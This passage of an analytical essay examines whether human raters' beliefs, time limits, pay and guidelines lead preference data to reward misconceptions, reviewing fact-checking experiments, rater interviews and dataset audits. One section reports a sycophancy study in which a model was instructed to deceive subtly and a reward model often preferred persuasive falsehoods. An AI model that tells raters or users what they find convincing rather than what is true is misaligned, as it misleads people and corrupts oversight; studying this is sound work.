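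The wording of the better answer could decide which answer wins. If it flatly predicted lower rents, people who expected no change in rents might pick at random. If everyone else chose the answer matching their beliefs 90% of the time, the wrong answer would win 54% of comparisons. If the better answer instead said that the building was unlikely to raise the rent, people who expected no change would mostly prefer it, and the wrong answer would win only 42%. The cautious version also fits the evidence on nearby rents more closely.

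This arithmetic probably overstates how firmly people hold their views. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Elmendorf warned against treating the predictions as real beliefs, because the same people gave inconsistent answers to nearly identical questions. If raters with a view followed it only 60% of the time, the flat prediction of lower rents would lose by just 51% to 49%. Other features of the answers, including the quality of their explanations, could then easily change which one won.

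The same team gave some people a summary of research on how moves into new buildings free up older homes, gave others a comparison with new and used cars, and showed others a short animated video from a housing campaign. Several of these increased both economic understanding and support for building, by 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY* (2024). The video worked best, with effects two to three times those of typical economic information or political messages. A chatbot answer that explains the chain of moves might therefore persuade the person rating it. But Elmendorf told Grossmann he couldn't say whether the video would still work if people also heard competing messages about developers getting rich, and a rater comparing these two answers would read both.

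## Experiments on whether raters' beliefs change what they mark as true

The estimates above for antibiotics, carbon taxes and rents assume that raters who hold a view choose the answer that matches it 90% of the time. Surveys can't test that figure, because pollsters ask people what they believe without asking them to rate anything. A few experiments come closer. Researchers record something about each person, then ask that person to judge whether statements are true or which of two answers is better.

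### Crowdworkers as fact-checkers

Much of the evidence comes from crowdsourced fact-checking, in which online workers judge statements that professionals have already checked. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023; revised 2025), a doctoral thesis, brings together several of these experiments and concludes that non-experts often agree with experts. The experiments also looked at which workers made more mistakes.

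Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, asked about 600 workers in the United States to judge statements by politicians, 120 of them American and 60 Australian. One was a governor's claim that Florida ranked first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten. Each worker judged nine of the statements, plus two with obvious answers that served as attention checks. Workers had to cite a web page for every verdict, using a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' pages.

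The researchers scored workers on how well they told true statements from false ones. Liberals scored 0.45 higher than conservatives, about a third of the typical spread between workers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.88, so the real gap could be close to zero. Workers who opposed a wall on the southern US border also scored higher than those who supported it. But scores did not differ significantly by party identification, views on climate regulation, education or income.

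Workers also attempted three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a standard test of whether people stop to reflect. For example, if three farmers plant three trees in three hours, how long do nine farmers need to plant nine trees? The tempting answer is nine hours, but the correct answer is three. Workers who did well on the puzzles were slightly better at telling true from false. The correlation was 0.15, which means puzzle scores account for about 2% of the variation in how well workers did this.

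*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), by many of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with 100 workers and 60 statements about COVID-19. Workers chose from six labels, and very conservative workers matched the experts' label 13% of the time, compared with 16 to 21% for the other political groups. Requiring an exact match is a strict test, and random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, very conservative workers scored 0.46 and the other groups scored 0.50 or 0.51. Only about nine workers described themselves as very conservative, so a few careless ones could have produced the gap.

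Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, ran the most careful test. They began with an existing dataset from 200 workers, in which Republicans and very conservative workers overestimated the truth of statements more than others did. Patterns that researchers find by searching through data often fail to recur, so the team registered seven hypotheses in advance and collected new judgments of the same 180 statements. (They report that 302 workers finished, but their total of 2,200 judgments is what 200 workers would produce at 11 each.)

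In the new data, the workers' own party made no significant difference, and workers did not significantly favour statements from the party they supported. Workers who trusted politics and government more were no less accurate, and scores on the reflection puzzles again predicted nothing. Workers with a stronger belief in science made slightly larger errors, the opposite of what the researchers expected, but this link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other traits.

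The results supported three hypotheses. Workers generally rated statements as truer than the experts did, by 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. They overestimated a statement's truth more if they liked the politician who made it (a correlation of 0.25), and workers who were more confident in their judgments made larger errors (a correlation of 0.20). Both correlations are modest, accounting for about 6% and 4% of the variation.

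| Trait | Roitero and colleagues, about 600 workers | COVID-19 study, 100 workers | Draws and colleagues, 200–302 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Liberals better than conservatives; no difference by party | Very conservative workers slightly worse | No difference by party |
| Education | No link | No strong link | Recorded but not tested |
| Reflection puzzles | Weak link | No link | No link |
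| Trust in politics | Not reported | Not reported | No link |
| Confidence | Not reported | Not reported | Confident workers less accurate |

The results suggest that knowing a worker's politics does little to predict how accurately they will judge a random political claim. An earlier experiment by La Barbera and colleagues found political background to be the main source of bias, so the question isn't settled. But the larger samples give no reason to expect big differences in accuracy between Democratic and Republican raters across all the claims they judge.

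Beliefs may still matter, because politics is a poor stand-in for what someone believes about a specific claim. Few Americans are likely to have had a view on prekindergarten places in Florida, for example. An average over 180 statements can also hide large effects on a few of them. If two groups differed by 30 percentage points on one statement in ten and not at all on the rest, the average difference would be only 3 points.

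The workers also had to look things up. In the COVID-19 study, they typically ran more than one search per statement and spent three to five minutes on each statement. A rater who compares two chatbot answers from memory is less likely to discover a mistake, so belief may influence those ratings more than it did in these experiments.

Other findings may matter less for chatbots than for fact-checking. A tendency to call everything true raises the rating of both answers in a pair, so it doesn't necessarily change which one the rater prefers. Liking the speaker should have little effect when both answers come from an unnamed AI. The finding about confidence is the most worrying, because confident raters are also the least likely to check.

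### A correction against a persuasive falsehood

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment much closer to preference rating. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. For each misconception, a user stated the false claim and asked the AI to comment. Crowdworkers then chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that argued persuasively that the user was right.

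Five crowdworkers judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons. They had passed a screening for this kind of work but received minimal instructions. They saw the prompt and the two answers and said which was better. The researchers wanted to see how well people supervise an AI on subjects they don't know, so they told the crowdworkers not to check facts elsewhere. The crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so they had no reason to feel flattered by an answer that agreed with those misconceptions.

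The raters usually preferred the correction to the persuasive falsehood, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers show the raters' results only in a chart. They also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored the falsehood above a bare objection, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. The falsehood usually lost to a full correction, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

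To produce the false answers, the researchers instructed a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and used a preference model to pick the best. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so the false answers had an advantage. The experiment probably overstates how often raters choose a falsehood in normal work, because ordinary chatbot answers aren't produced this way. It is a better guide to what could happen if training pushed a model towards whatever raters find convincing.

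The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each was to be true, which they used as a rough guide to how likely people were to believe it. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so the first six levels differ only in how close to zero its estimates were.

The difficulty levels don't match survey findings about people's beliefs. The belief that going out with wet hair causes colds is in the second-easiest level, although many American parents act on it. The claim that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer, which is false in the northern hemisphere and true in the southern, is in the fourth. The claim that sugar makes children hyperactive appears twice in the sixth, in slightly different words.

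The hardest level mixes popular errors with other kinds of claims. Most people have no opinion on one of these, that a probability density can never exceed one. Another, that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, is closer to a contested question than a misconception. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the 266 statements may be true. Crowdworkers may have done worse on the harder levels because they held the misconceptions, because they knew nothing about the subject, or because the supposed error was debatable.

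The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked the crowdworkers what they believed. Suppose the false answer won 30% of comparisons on some misconception. This would happen if a quarter of crowdworkers believed the misconception and everyone chose the answer matching their beliefs 90% of the time. It would also happen if none of them believed it beforehand but a well-written argument persuaded 30% of them. Some might also have known the claim was false but chosen the answer defending it because they thought it was better written, since they were asked which answer was better rather than which was true.

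If crowdworkers already hold the false belief, a developer needs to make them check it or recruit different people. If the writing persuades them, the developer could remove persuasive flourishes from both answers or show a rebuttal alongside each. Sharma and colleagues also analysed existing preference data and found that raters tended to favour answers matching the user's views, but that analysis didn't include the raters' own beliefs either.

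### Errors that raters overlook

A rater's beliefs can only affect a rating if the rater pays attention to facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors affect ratings. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in AI answers and a separate group to score the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The answers summarised news, described products or explained how to do things.

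The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information the user had supplied lowered it much less.

This estimate counts only the errors that the first group of crowdworkers noticed, and they missed most errors. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously, assertively or normally, and personally checked a sample of the answers. The table excludes refusals.

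| Style of answer | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers judged the assertive answers to be the most accurate of the three, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers at about a tenth of the rate the researchers did. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so raters without that instruction may do worse.

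The researchers' figures are rough. They checked 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles (the other two used simple and complex language), and they had designed the experiment themselves. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Even so, sampling error can't easily explain why crowdworkers and researchers ranked the styles in opposite orders.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may sound more assertive. A preference for assertive answers could favour misconceptions, because a popular error is often easier to state without qualifications than the truth is. For example, an answer could flatly state that "Antibiotics will clear up your flu", while a careful answer might say that antibiotics don't treat flu, but that a doctor could still prescribe them for a bacterial infection that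 follows it.

General impressions also affected judgments of fact. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a prompt with an answer to a different one. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, though their facts were no worse. Conversely, people who had searched an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than other people's scores did. So a rater who judges an answer as a whole may never check a passing claim against their own beliefs, right or wrong.

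### Newer studies of AI answers

In the largest recent experiment to record raters' politics, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured perceived political slant by showing 10,007 Americans unlabeled pairs of answers from 24 language models to questions on 30 political topics. Participants made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each, and even many Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

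This experiment links a person's party to their judgment of an AI answer on a far larger scale than the fact-checking studies. But most of the topics involve trade-offs between values, so an answer can lean left without being false. The experiment also didn't record what participants believed about the facts in each answer, so we can't tell whether those who saw a slant disputed the facts or only the emphasis.

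Other researchers have measured beliefs directly, but they were studying persuasion. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants gave their view of factual claims before and after reading an AI's answer, which was always correct. The share who agreed with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, so disagreement fell by nearly half. This is encouraging for rating work because a rater may drop a misconception after reading a good correction. In a comparison, however, the rater also reads an answer that supports the misconception.

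People's willingness to be corrected also depends on what they think of the AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. Attacks on ChatGPT's political neutrality made it less persuasive. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people were more likely to accept a chatbot's correct answer if they trusted chatbots and knew the topic, and much less likely if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Two raters with the same belief might therefore respond differently to the same correction.

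Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, came closest to connecting beliefs with ratings. In two studies, participants read a piece of misinformation about gun control and a correction from an automated fact-checker. People believed the misinformation more when it fitted their prior beliefs, though less so if the researchers had told them the fact-checker was 97% accurate. Prior beliefs were also related to how reliable people thought the fact-checker was after the correction, especially when the researchers had described it as not very accurate. That resembles a rater marking down an AI for contradicting them. But participants judged a fact-checker's reliability rather than choosing between two answers, and people have unusually strong feelings about gun control.

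We can't learn much from these results about raters outside the United States. The fact-checking workers, the people who judged slant and those who argued with ChatGPT were all in America, and Hosking and colleagues used only native English speakers. Nobody has run a similar experiment to test whether Indian raters, most of whom probably think antibiotics treat flu, reward answers that include this claim.

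### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that asks raters what they believe about a fact and then records which of two AI answers about it they prefer. The whole chain from survey to reward depends on two numbers that such an experiment would supply. Let $b$ be the share of raters who hold a misconception, $f_B$ the chance that a believer chooses the false answer, and $f_N$ the chance that anyone else does. The false answer then wins this share of comparisons:

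$$b\,f_B+(1-b)\,f_N$$

It wins more than half when $b$ exceeds

$$b^*=\frac{0.5-f_N}{f_B-f_N}$$

If believers choose the false answer 90% of the time and others choose it 10% of the time, as assumed, the threshold is 50%. If believers chose it only 70% of the time, perhaps because a good correction changed some minds, the threshold would rise to 67%. If believers chose it 90% of the time but others chose it 25% of the time, as in the earlier example of a truth that sounds strange, the threshold would fall to 38%. Raters could therefore favor or reject a misconception that 45% of them hold, depending on these two rates, which nobody has measured.

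To test whether raters' beliefs affect their ratings, researchers could recruit raters in several countries where AI companies find them, such as the United States, India and the Philippines. A quiz would ask about 20 common misconceptions, mixed with other questions, and record how sure people were of each answer. Researchers should pay for correct answers, as Prior and colleagues did. A week or two later, when the raters had mostly forgotten the quiz, they would compare pairs of AI answers as part of an ordinary rating job.

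In each pair of answers, one would repeat a misconception and the other state the truth, with the same length, tone and confidence. Other versions would make the false answer more assertive or mention the claim only in passing, to test how much style and attention matter. The researchers would let a random half of the raters look things up. Afterwards they would ask all the raters about the facts again, to find out who had changed their mind while reading.

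Believers may also be less educated or less careful than other people, so comparing the two groups would not be quite enough. Most raters would hold some of the 20 misconceptions and not others, so the researchers could compare each person's choices on the two sets. They could also try to change the beliefs of a randomly chosen half of the raters, by having them read a short explanation of the seasons in an apparently unrelated task a few days before rating. If this lowered the share who believed the misconception by 30 percentage points and the false answer's win rate by 24 points, the ratio of 0.8 would match the difference between the assumed 90% and 10%. If the win rate fell by only 6 points, belief would matter much less than in the earlier examples.

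The experiment could be small and inexpensive. It would take about 390 comparisons per group to distinguish a group that chooses the false answer 60% of the time from one that chooses it 50% of the time, or somewhat more if each rater supplies several. Roitero and colleagues collected 5,400 judgments by paying workers $1.50 for each set of 11 statements, or about $900 for 600 people before the platform's fees. AI companies could spend even less by adding a quiz to the screening tests their raters already take and matching each rater's answers to their later ratings.

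## Time limits, pay and instructions: evidence from rating work

A rater who is wrong about what causes the seasons could find the right explanation online in a minute. Whether they look depends on how sure they feel, how much time they have, whether checking costs them money, and what guidelines they were given.

In the invented pool, the false explanation of the seasons wins 58% of comparisons. Suppose a share $s$ of raters, drawn equally from believers and others, look up the answer and then always choose correctly. The false answer's share of wins becomes

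$$0.58\,(1-s)$$

and it loses its majority once $s$ passes about 14%. The table applies the original example's training settings.

| Raters who check | Comparisons the false answer wins | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 89% |
| 10% | 52% | 45% |
| 20% | 46% | 7% |
| 30% | 41% | 0.7% |

Checking can therefore remove the false answer's majority only if some believers do it. If only believers check, about 15% of them is enough. If every believer feels too sure to look anything up, the false answer wins at least 54% of comparisons, even if everyone else checks. People mostly look up what they doubt, so a real pool of raters may be closer to this case.

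### Deadlines and pay

The fullest account of rating under deadlines comes from a September 2025 Guardian report, based on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Casilli (2025) reproduces the report in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater said that six months into the job, her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

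If a task contains two such answers, reading them at an ordinary pace takes about four minutes and leaves 11 for everything else, down from 26. A 500-word answer about health or history can easily contain 20 claims. Workers in the COVID-19 fact-checking study typically spent three to five minutes on a single statement. At that speed, a rater has time to check two or three claims under the shorter timer, compared with five to eight before.

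Other workers described similar pressure. One had ten minutes per task. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but supervisors soon complained that she was taking too long. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". The report that the timer was halved comes from one person, and other projects may have had different limits.

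Workers said GlobalLogic's wages started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters". An hourly wage doesn't in itself discourage checking, but a fixed payment per task does, because raters earn less per hour the longer they check. AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed 15 American data workers in 2025, including one at Telus, another supplier of raters to Google. That worker said the company might pay for only the five minutes it had estimated when a task took ten. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the same organisations' survey of 160 workers, that task would pay $1.25, and the rater would earn $7.50 an hour, just above the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, said that some tasks had a time limit and paid nothing once it passed.

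In the survey, 69% of workers had to meet estimated times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Skipping may keep some hasty judgments out of the data, but it also leaves the longest answers to workers who are willing to rush.

A union and an advocacy group ran this survey and recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to respond. OpenAI's early contractors were more positive. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the InstructGPT raters, all 19 who replied said their instructions were clear, and 17 said the pay was fair. That survey was anonymous, but the company paying the raters ran it.

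Not all rating work is badly paid, either. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialist work at $150 an hour or more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's analysis of vacancies open to US residents, reports that in early December 2026 the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform. These are offers rather than earnings, and they don't show how long a specialist may spend on each answer. A well-paid lawyer with a five-minute limit would still have to rate a passing claim about antibiotics from memory.

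AI companies have some control over these limits. In outsourced data work, the client agrees on an average handling time for each type of task, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. A company that wanted raters to do more checking could agree to a longer time and pay for it.

### When two raters disagree

One GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that a second rater often judged the same task, and that the two had to meet if their ratings differed. She said "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Researchers told the newspaper that working together can improve accuracy. But Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of labour, warned that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result.

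In the invented pool, two raters chosen at random both pick the false explanation of the seasons 34% of the time, both pick the true one 18% of the time, and disagree the other 49% (the figures don't add up to 100 because of rounding). If each side wins half the disagreements, the false answer still gets 58%. It loses its majority only if the rater who chose the true answer wins about two thirds of the disagreements. That could happen if raters had to show each other a source. It is less likely if the more confident person wins, because Draws and colleagues found that confident fact-checkers made larger errors.

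Disagreement between raters is also an easy way to tell that an answer needs checking. If the developer looked up the answer whenever two raters in this pool disagreed, the false answer would survive only in the 34% of cases where both had chosen it. A forced consensus hides the disagreement, because the final record shows two people in agreement.

Pressure to agree can also influence raters before any meeting. The same worker said popularity could come before objectivity. In the invented pool, a rater who picks the false answer matches a randomly chosen colleague 58% of the time, while one who picks the true answer matches 42% of the time. A company that rewarded agreement would therefore give even well-informed raters a reason to choose the popular false answer. The interviews don't establish whether GlobalLogic scored its raters this way.

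### Questions outside a rater's knowledge

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background skipping a niche cardiology question. Google then told raters not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which cites internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a consent form.

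One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to send the question to someone better qualified. A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would assess only what they understood, such as formatting. This reasoning holds if the developer keeps judgments about formatting and truth separate. If it combines them into one overall preference, a well-formatted wrong answer could be rated above a correct answer with poor formatting.

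Some raters said they had to judge accuracy anyway. A super rater on the US west coast told the Guardian that he received several questions a day he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently been asked to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, of which he had "no knowledge".

The no-skipping rule probably does more harm on specialist questions than on popular misconceptions. Under the old rule, a rater who knew nothing about heart rhythms would have skipped a question about them, but a rater who was sure that antibiotics cure flu would not have skipped a question about that, because it doesn't seem to need an expert. Both rules depend on raters recognising what they don't know, and people generally don't recognise their own misconceptions.

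Google told the Guardian that these ratings are one of many data points that it combines to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". One rater said that they had no idea how anyone used their work. If Google is right, these raters' misconceptions don't become part of a reward model in the way that the first section described. They could still have an indirect effect, since a company that compares two versions of a chatbot by their ratings will tend to release the one that raters prefer.

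Ten interviews show that some people worked under these conditions, but not how many, and unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a journalist. A leaked guideline shows what a company asked for, but raters may have ignored or misread it. Neither source includes the ratings, so neither can show that a shorter timer led anyone to reward a falsehood. GlobalLogic or Google could test this by planting known errors in answers and comparing how often raters catch them when given 15 minutes or 30.

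### What the guidelines reward

Guidelines can lead raters to choose an answer they know is false. Even in InstructGPT's final evaluations, which put truthfulness before helpfulness, OpenAI told raters to prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

Suppose a parent asks for help planning a birthday party. One answer gives a detailed schedule but says the cake will make the children hyperactive. The other has no errors but is too vague to use. Under OpenAI's exception, a rater who knows the claim about sugar is false should still choose the first answer. The case for choosing it is even stronger when raters put helpfulness first, as they did for the training data.

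In the invented pool, raters who knew what causes the seasons chose the false answer 10% of the time. If a rule about helpfulness raised that to 30%, the false answer would win 66% of comparisons instead of 58%. It would then win half of comparisons even if believers made up only a third of the pool, by the formula in the previous section.

Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first because prioritizing truthfulness or harmlessness would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. Their trained models still did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA overall, although the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

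In the same project, OpenAI encouraged raters to mark two answers as tied if they seemed equally good, and dropped the ties before training the reward model. A rater who couldn't tell which of two claims was true could therefore avoid adding a guess to the data. The option didn't help with raters who confidently believed a false claim, because they had no reason to mark a tie.

Google's guidelines for Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, let raters rely more on their own beliefs. In some cases in 2023, Google told raters to grade answers from their current knowledge or a quick web search, without "a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

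By 2025, a GlobalLogic worker was describing stricter criteria, including whether an answer was true and cited accurate sources. She also said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. A document from April 2025 allowed the model to repeat lies without committing a safety violation, as long as it hadn't produced them itself. If a user stated a misconception, an answer that repeated it could therefore pass on safety, though raters could presumably still mark it down for accuracy.

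The most detailed reporting on political instructions concerns xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Business Insider's 2025 investigation *Inside Grok's war on woke* drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. It reported that new "tutors", as xAI calls its raters, had to study a document with ten principles, among them to be unbiased and not to "follow popular narratives uncritically". In the document, xAI also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and gave them sample answers it had already graded.

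Few of the published examples involve a factual error. One answer listed US government measures at the Mexican border, such as more patrol agents and faster asylum processing. xAI graded it a violation for leaving out the government's critics, without disputing any of the facts. Another answer agreed that people can be racist towards white people, but added that racism is often systemic and its effects may differ between groups. In the document, xAI called for "a hard yes" and graded this a violation too. That dispute is partly about what "racism" means, so a tutor who followed the instruction wouldn't be rewarding a misconception.

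Two people with knowledge of another xAI project described it as work on "political neutrality". Business Insider reports that it focused on teaching Grok to encourage openness to unproven ideas that people might otherwise dismiss as conspiracy theories. That is reasonable for a claim with thin evidence on both sides, but a well-informed tutor who applied it to the claim that the Moon landing was staged would have to favour an answer that treats a settled question as open. The onboarding document also warned against pretending that both sides have merit when they don't, so tutors had to decide whether a question was open or settled.

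The instruction about popular narratives is also open-ended. It would help raters reject a common mistake about antibiotics and flu, but a tutor could also use it to reject a well-supported scientific consensus. Tutors' own beliefs, rather than the guidelines, determine which narratives they find suspect. One worker thought xAI's training process was designed to filter out people with left-leaning views, which would narrow the range of those beliefs. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to Business Insider, and most of its competitors' instructions are private, so it is hard to judge how unusual xAI's are.

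CBS News notes that an AI grader can follow the same manual. It may also apply the manual more consistently than tired workers do. A rule that favours a false answer would then affect every rating, not only those by people who remembered the rule.

### Experiments on time, bonuses and search

Researchers have tested time pressure mostly on news headlines. In a 2020 experiment, Bago, Rand and Pennycook asked people to judge headlines quickly while holding a pattern in memory, then let them reconsider without time pressure. After reconsidering, people believed false headlines less and true ones about as much as before. Sultan and colleagues found in 2022 that time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. These experiments compared seconds of thought with somewhat longer, so they are only loosely relevant to a timer cut from 30 minutes to 15. Extra time probably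 helps most with headlines that sound absurd on reflection, whereas someone who learned as a child that antibiotics cure flu won't discover the mistake by thinking harder.

Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. In the first experiment of *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, 462 American adults judged 16 political headlines, half of them false. A bonus of up to $1 for correct answers made people more accurate and less biased towards their own party. This result is consistent with the paid surveys of political facts described earlier, in which money reduced partisan answers more than it reduced ignorance.

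*The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* (Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang, 2025) found no such benefit. In the study, 662 Americans judged 18 news items that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated entirely true or entirely false. Everyone received $3, and a randomly chosen half also earned 20 cents per correct answer. Separately, half could click a button to reveal the correct verdict on up to nine items.

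| Average share of correct answers | Flat payment | Payment plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| Button available | 72.1% | 72.5% |

The bonus didn't change accuracy or how often people used the button. Both groups used it about 40% of the time. A follow-up that paid $1 per correct answer also found no significant difference. Two thirds of the items had a political slant, so a lack of partisan topics can't explain why the results differed from those of the other experiment.

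The people with a button seem to have checked the items they would have got wrong no more often than the others. If someone checked 40% of the items at random, got all of those right, and did as well as the group without a button on the rest, they would score 40% plus 53.6% of the remaining 60%, or about 72%. That is almost exactly what the researchers found. People checked less when they had already heard of an item or thought it easy to judge. In a follow-up experiment, making people familiar with an item beforehand cut their checking by 15%. Popular misconceptions are familiar and seem easy to judge, so raters may leave them unchecked even when one click would show them the truth.

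Real raters have to search for the truth themselves, and searching can mislead them. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with Americans and recent news articles. Six professional fact-checkers also judged each article, and their most common verdict counted as correct. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points (19%) more likely to call a false or misleading article true.

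In the second, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who first recognised it as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who first believed it corrected their verdict. The overall effect of searching was 7.1 points. It was about as large when people judged the same articles three to six months later, and for articles about COVID-19 in June 2020, so neither the passage of time nor heavy press coverage removed it.

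In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results that people saw, to help look for the cause. The effect was concentrated among those whose results included lower-quality sources. A false story often uses distinctive phrases that reputable outlets don't. Someone who types those phrases into a search engine may find several sites repeating the story and none refuting it.

Searches have also helped people judge misleading content. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, they had doubted the videos from the start, so a search was less likely to mislead them.

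Most of the misconceptions in the earlier sections should be easier to check than breaking news. But a search on whether new apartments raise rents turns up pages from campaigners on both sides, and a rater may stop at the first page that confirms what they already thought. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results. If a similar model wrote the answers under review, the summary may contain the same mistakes.

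The opening calculation assumed that everyone who checks then chooses correctly. If they do so with probability $c$, the share of raters who must check before the false answer loses its majority is

$$s^*=\frac{0.08}{c-0.42}$$

About 17% of raters must check if $c$ is 90%, 29% if it is 70%, and 44% if it is 60%. If $c$ is below 50%, raters would choose the false answer more often than the true one even if they all checked. A developer can raise $c$ by telling raters to search for the underlying question, such as "do antibiotics treat flu", instead of pasting in the answer's own words.

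## Audits of public preference datasets

Several preference datasets are public and, unlike interviews and leaked guidelines, include the raters' choices between responses. These records can show whether a dataset rewards a particular false claim, though they rarely show what the raters believed.

### How to audit a dataset

An auditor would begin with a list of misconceptions. Each entry needs a precisely worded false claim, a source that refutes it, and a survey showing how many people believe it. "Antibiotics cure flu" qualifies, but "a daily glass of wine protects the heart" belongs on a separate list of contested questions. The auditor should finalise the list before looking at the raters' choices, to avoid favouring misconceptions that the raters rewarded.

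The next step is to find responses that touch on these subjects. The search has to cover the responses as well as the prompts, because a search of the prompts alone would miss a party-planning answer that mentions hyperactive children in passing.

Two people then label each response as repeating, correcting or avoiding the misconception, without knowing which response the rater chose. Software can help, but a correction often quotes the myth it rejects, so its wording can be nearly the same as that of an answer that repeats the myth. A pair is useful only if exactly one response repeats the misconception. The auditor should also separate pairs where the other response corrects the misconception from pairs where it avoids it. Some responses avoid a claim by refusing to answer, and Hosking and colleagues found that refusals hurt ratings more than factual errors do.

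The auditor can now count how often the false response won. Suppose raters chose it in 120 of 400 pairs, or 30%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{400}}\approx0.045$$

or about 4.5 points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 25.5% and 34.5%. That would be good evidence that these raters usually prefer the truth. But if the 400 pairs cover 20 misconceptions equally, each one has only 20 pairs and a margin of about 20 points. An average of 30% could then hide a few misconceptions that win most of their comparisons. It takes about 150 pairs on a single misconception to tell a 58% win rate from an even split, and more if a few raters supplied most of the choices.

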